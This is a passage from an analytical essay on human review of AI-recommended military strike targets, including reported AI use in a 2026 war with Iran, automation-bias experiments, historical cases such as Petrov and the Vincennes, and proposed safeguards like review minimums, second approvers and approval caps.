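Reporting on the 2026 war with Iran is in some ways more limited. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military also reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. Kahn and colleagues write that senior commanders received information through Maven within minutes, rather than the hours or days it used to take.

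Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, wrote on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His statement establishes the official policy, but not who reviewed each target, what evidence they saw or how many targets they refused.

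If 1,000 targets needed approval in 24 hours and one person approved them all without a break, there would be a new one every 86 seconds. Sharing the work changes the picture considerably:

| People approving at any one time | Average time for each target | People needed for three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 |
| 10 | About 14 minutes | 30 |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 150 |

The number of people who approved targets is unknown. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention that an American army corps once used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, but that was a demonstration several years before the war, and those 20 did much more than approve targets. It is also unclear whether people approved all 1,000 targets that day, because a target can be identified without being attacked, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war began.

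The fourteen-minute figure does not prove that anyone approved a strike without scrutiny. Fourteen minutes could be enough to review a strike on a radar station that analysts had studied for years, but far too little for one on a house in a crowded street. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a mere formality when recommendations come faster than people can question them.

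Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The law of war and ordinary targeting procedures still apply to the resulting strikes, but neither sets a minimum for how closely an officer must examine the software's recommendations.

### Strikes that people stopped

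Human approval also prevents some wrongful strikes, though this is harder to document because an abandoned strike leaves no damage to investigate. The Israeli military has released several videos of crews abandoning attacks on Gaza after noticing civilians nearby. Nothing suggests the videos are fake, but the military chose which ones to release. They show that crews sometimes stop in time, but not how often, because there is no count of all the strikes that crews abandoned or of those they should have abandoned.

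The experiments offer some support for human approval. People seem somewhat reluctant to kill on a machine's recommendation when they can see what might go wrong. In both of Holbrook's studies, volunteers who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. The Israeli personnel became more cautious about the algorithm as the danger to civilians grew.

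The best-known refusal comes from outside drone warfare. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Most people who approve small drone strikes will not have such good reasons to doubt the computer, because an attack on one more suspected militant looks ordinary.

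### A minimum time and a second source

A minimum review time is the easiest remedy to write into law. The Patriot inquiry provides some evidence for it, since waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Kabul strike is evidence against relying on it, because hours of watching only made people surer of their mistake. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could differ in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in the time allowed, so the result does not show the effect of extra time. None of the experiments here tested a minimum time by itself.

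If officers had to wait two minutes before approving a strike, they could comply without reviewing anything. The wait would do more good if they had information to examine during it.

Separate evidence therefore seems the more promising remedy, and the clearest attempt to require it is the House bill that would make commanders verify AI-selected targets with a non-AI source. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple, or too demanding to follow, can increase misplaced trust. An officer should therefore see the original video, with its date, as well as the software's account of why it chose the target.

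Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But their own volunteers had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed theirs when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only if people can recheck the evidence when the machine contradicts them.

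### A second approver

Suppose one approver misses 20 of every 100 wrong targets. If a second approver, working independently, also misses one in five, only four will get past both. But if the second sees the same screen and shares the same assumptions, nearly all 20 may get through. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, several people watched the same car and largely reinforced one another's judgements.

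Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their conclusions. Tossell's experiment provides a little evidence for this, because opposing advice undid much of the effect of the first recommendation. But many cadets seem to have followed whoever spoke last, so a forceful colleague could talk an officer out of a well-founded doubt as easily as out of a mistake.

The *Vincennes* case shows why a second, independent judgement can matter. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was following the same airliner on his own equipment and had concluded that it was no threat, but he had no formal say in the decision. If the rules had required both captains to agree, the airliner would probably have survived. In a real attack, the crew of the *Vincennes* might have died because of the delay, but a delay would do very little harm before a planned strike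 on a house.

### Training and the freedom to refuse

The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but they don't prove that it caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with members of the public who had taken the test three years earlier.

The content of training probably matters more than the number of hours. The Patriot crew had plenty of training, but it taught them to trust the machine. A better course would show officers the software's actual mistakes, including recent ones. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that military units record both system flaws and users' errors, and assign an officer to collect these records. It presents this as good practice, by analogy with how the armed services already report accidents.

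Commanders could also put known false targets into the approval queue and see which officers reject them. Airports use a similar method to keep screeners alert, with X-ray machines that sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The test would measure whether refusals were correct, which a refusal rate alone cannot do. The software would have to make it impossible for anyone to attack a planted target, and officers might start to treat suspicious cases as tests.

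None of this helps an officer who is afraid to refuse a strike. The experiments here did not test that fear, because their participants had no career to lose by disagreeing. The armed forces could stop measuring officers' performance by how many strikes they approve, and let them refuse by saying only that the evidence is insufficient. Whoever wants the strike would then have to find better evidence.

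### Caps on approvals

A cap on approvals per hour would stop commanders from giving an officer more targets than the officer could properly review. If each target needs at least five minutes, the cap would be 12 an hour, or fewer to allow for breaks. It would work best with a minimum review time per target, since otherwise an officer could approve all 12 in the first two minutes. No experiment described here tested a cap, and the right number would depend on the targets.

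Commanders could get round a cap on approvals per person by appointing more approvers. This would do little to weaken the cap if the new approvers were properly trained, because the cap is meant to make an army that wants to attack more targets devote more human attention to them.

Shereshevsky gives a different reason to limit the pace. The law of war does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and armies have often spared some partly because they could not find or attack them all. In his illustration, a human process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if officers checked every target correctly, they could approve far more destruction than before without approving an unlawful strike.

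Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have discussed tightening the rule on civilian harm for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that people would argue over what counts as high value, and that an enemy might move more of its forces among civilians. Unlike a cap on approvals, though, such a threshold would still restrain an army that hired as many approvers as it wanted.
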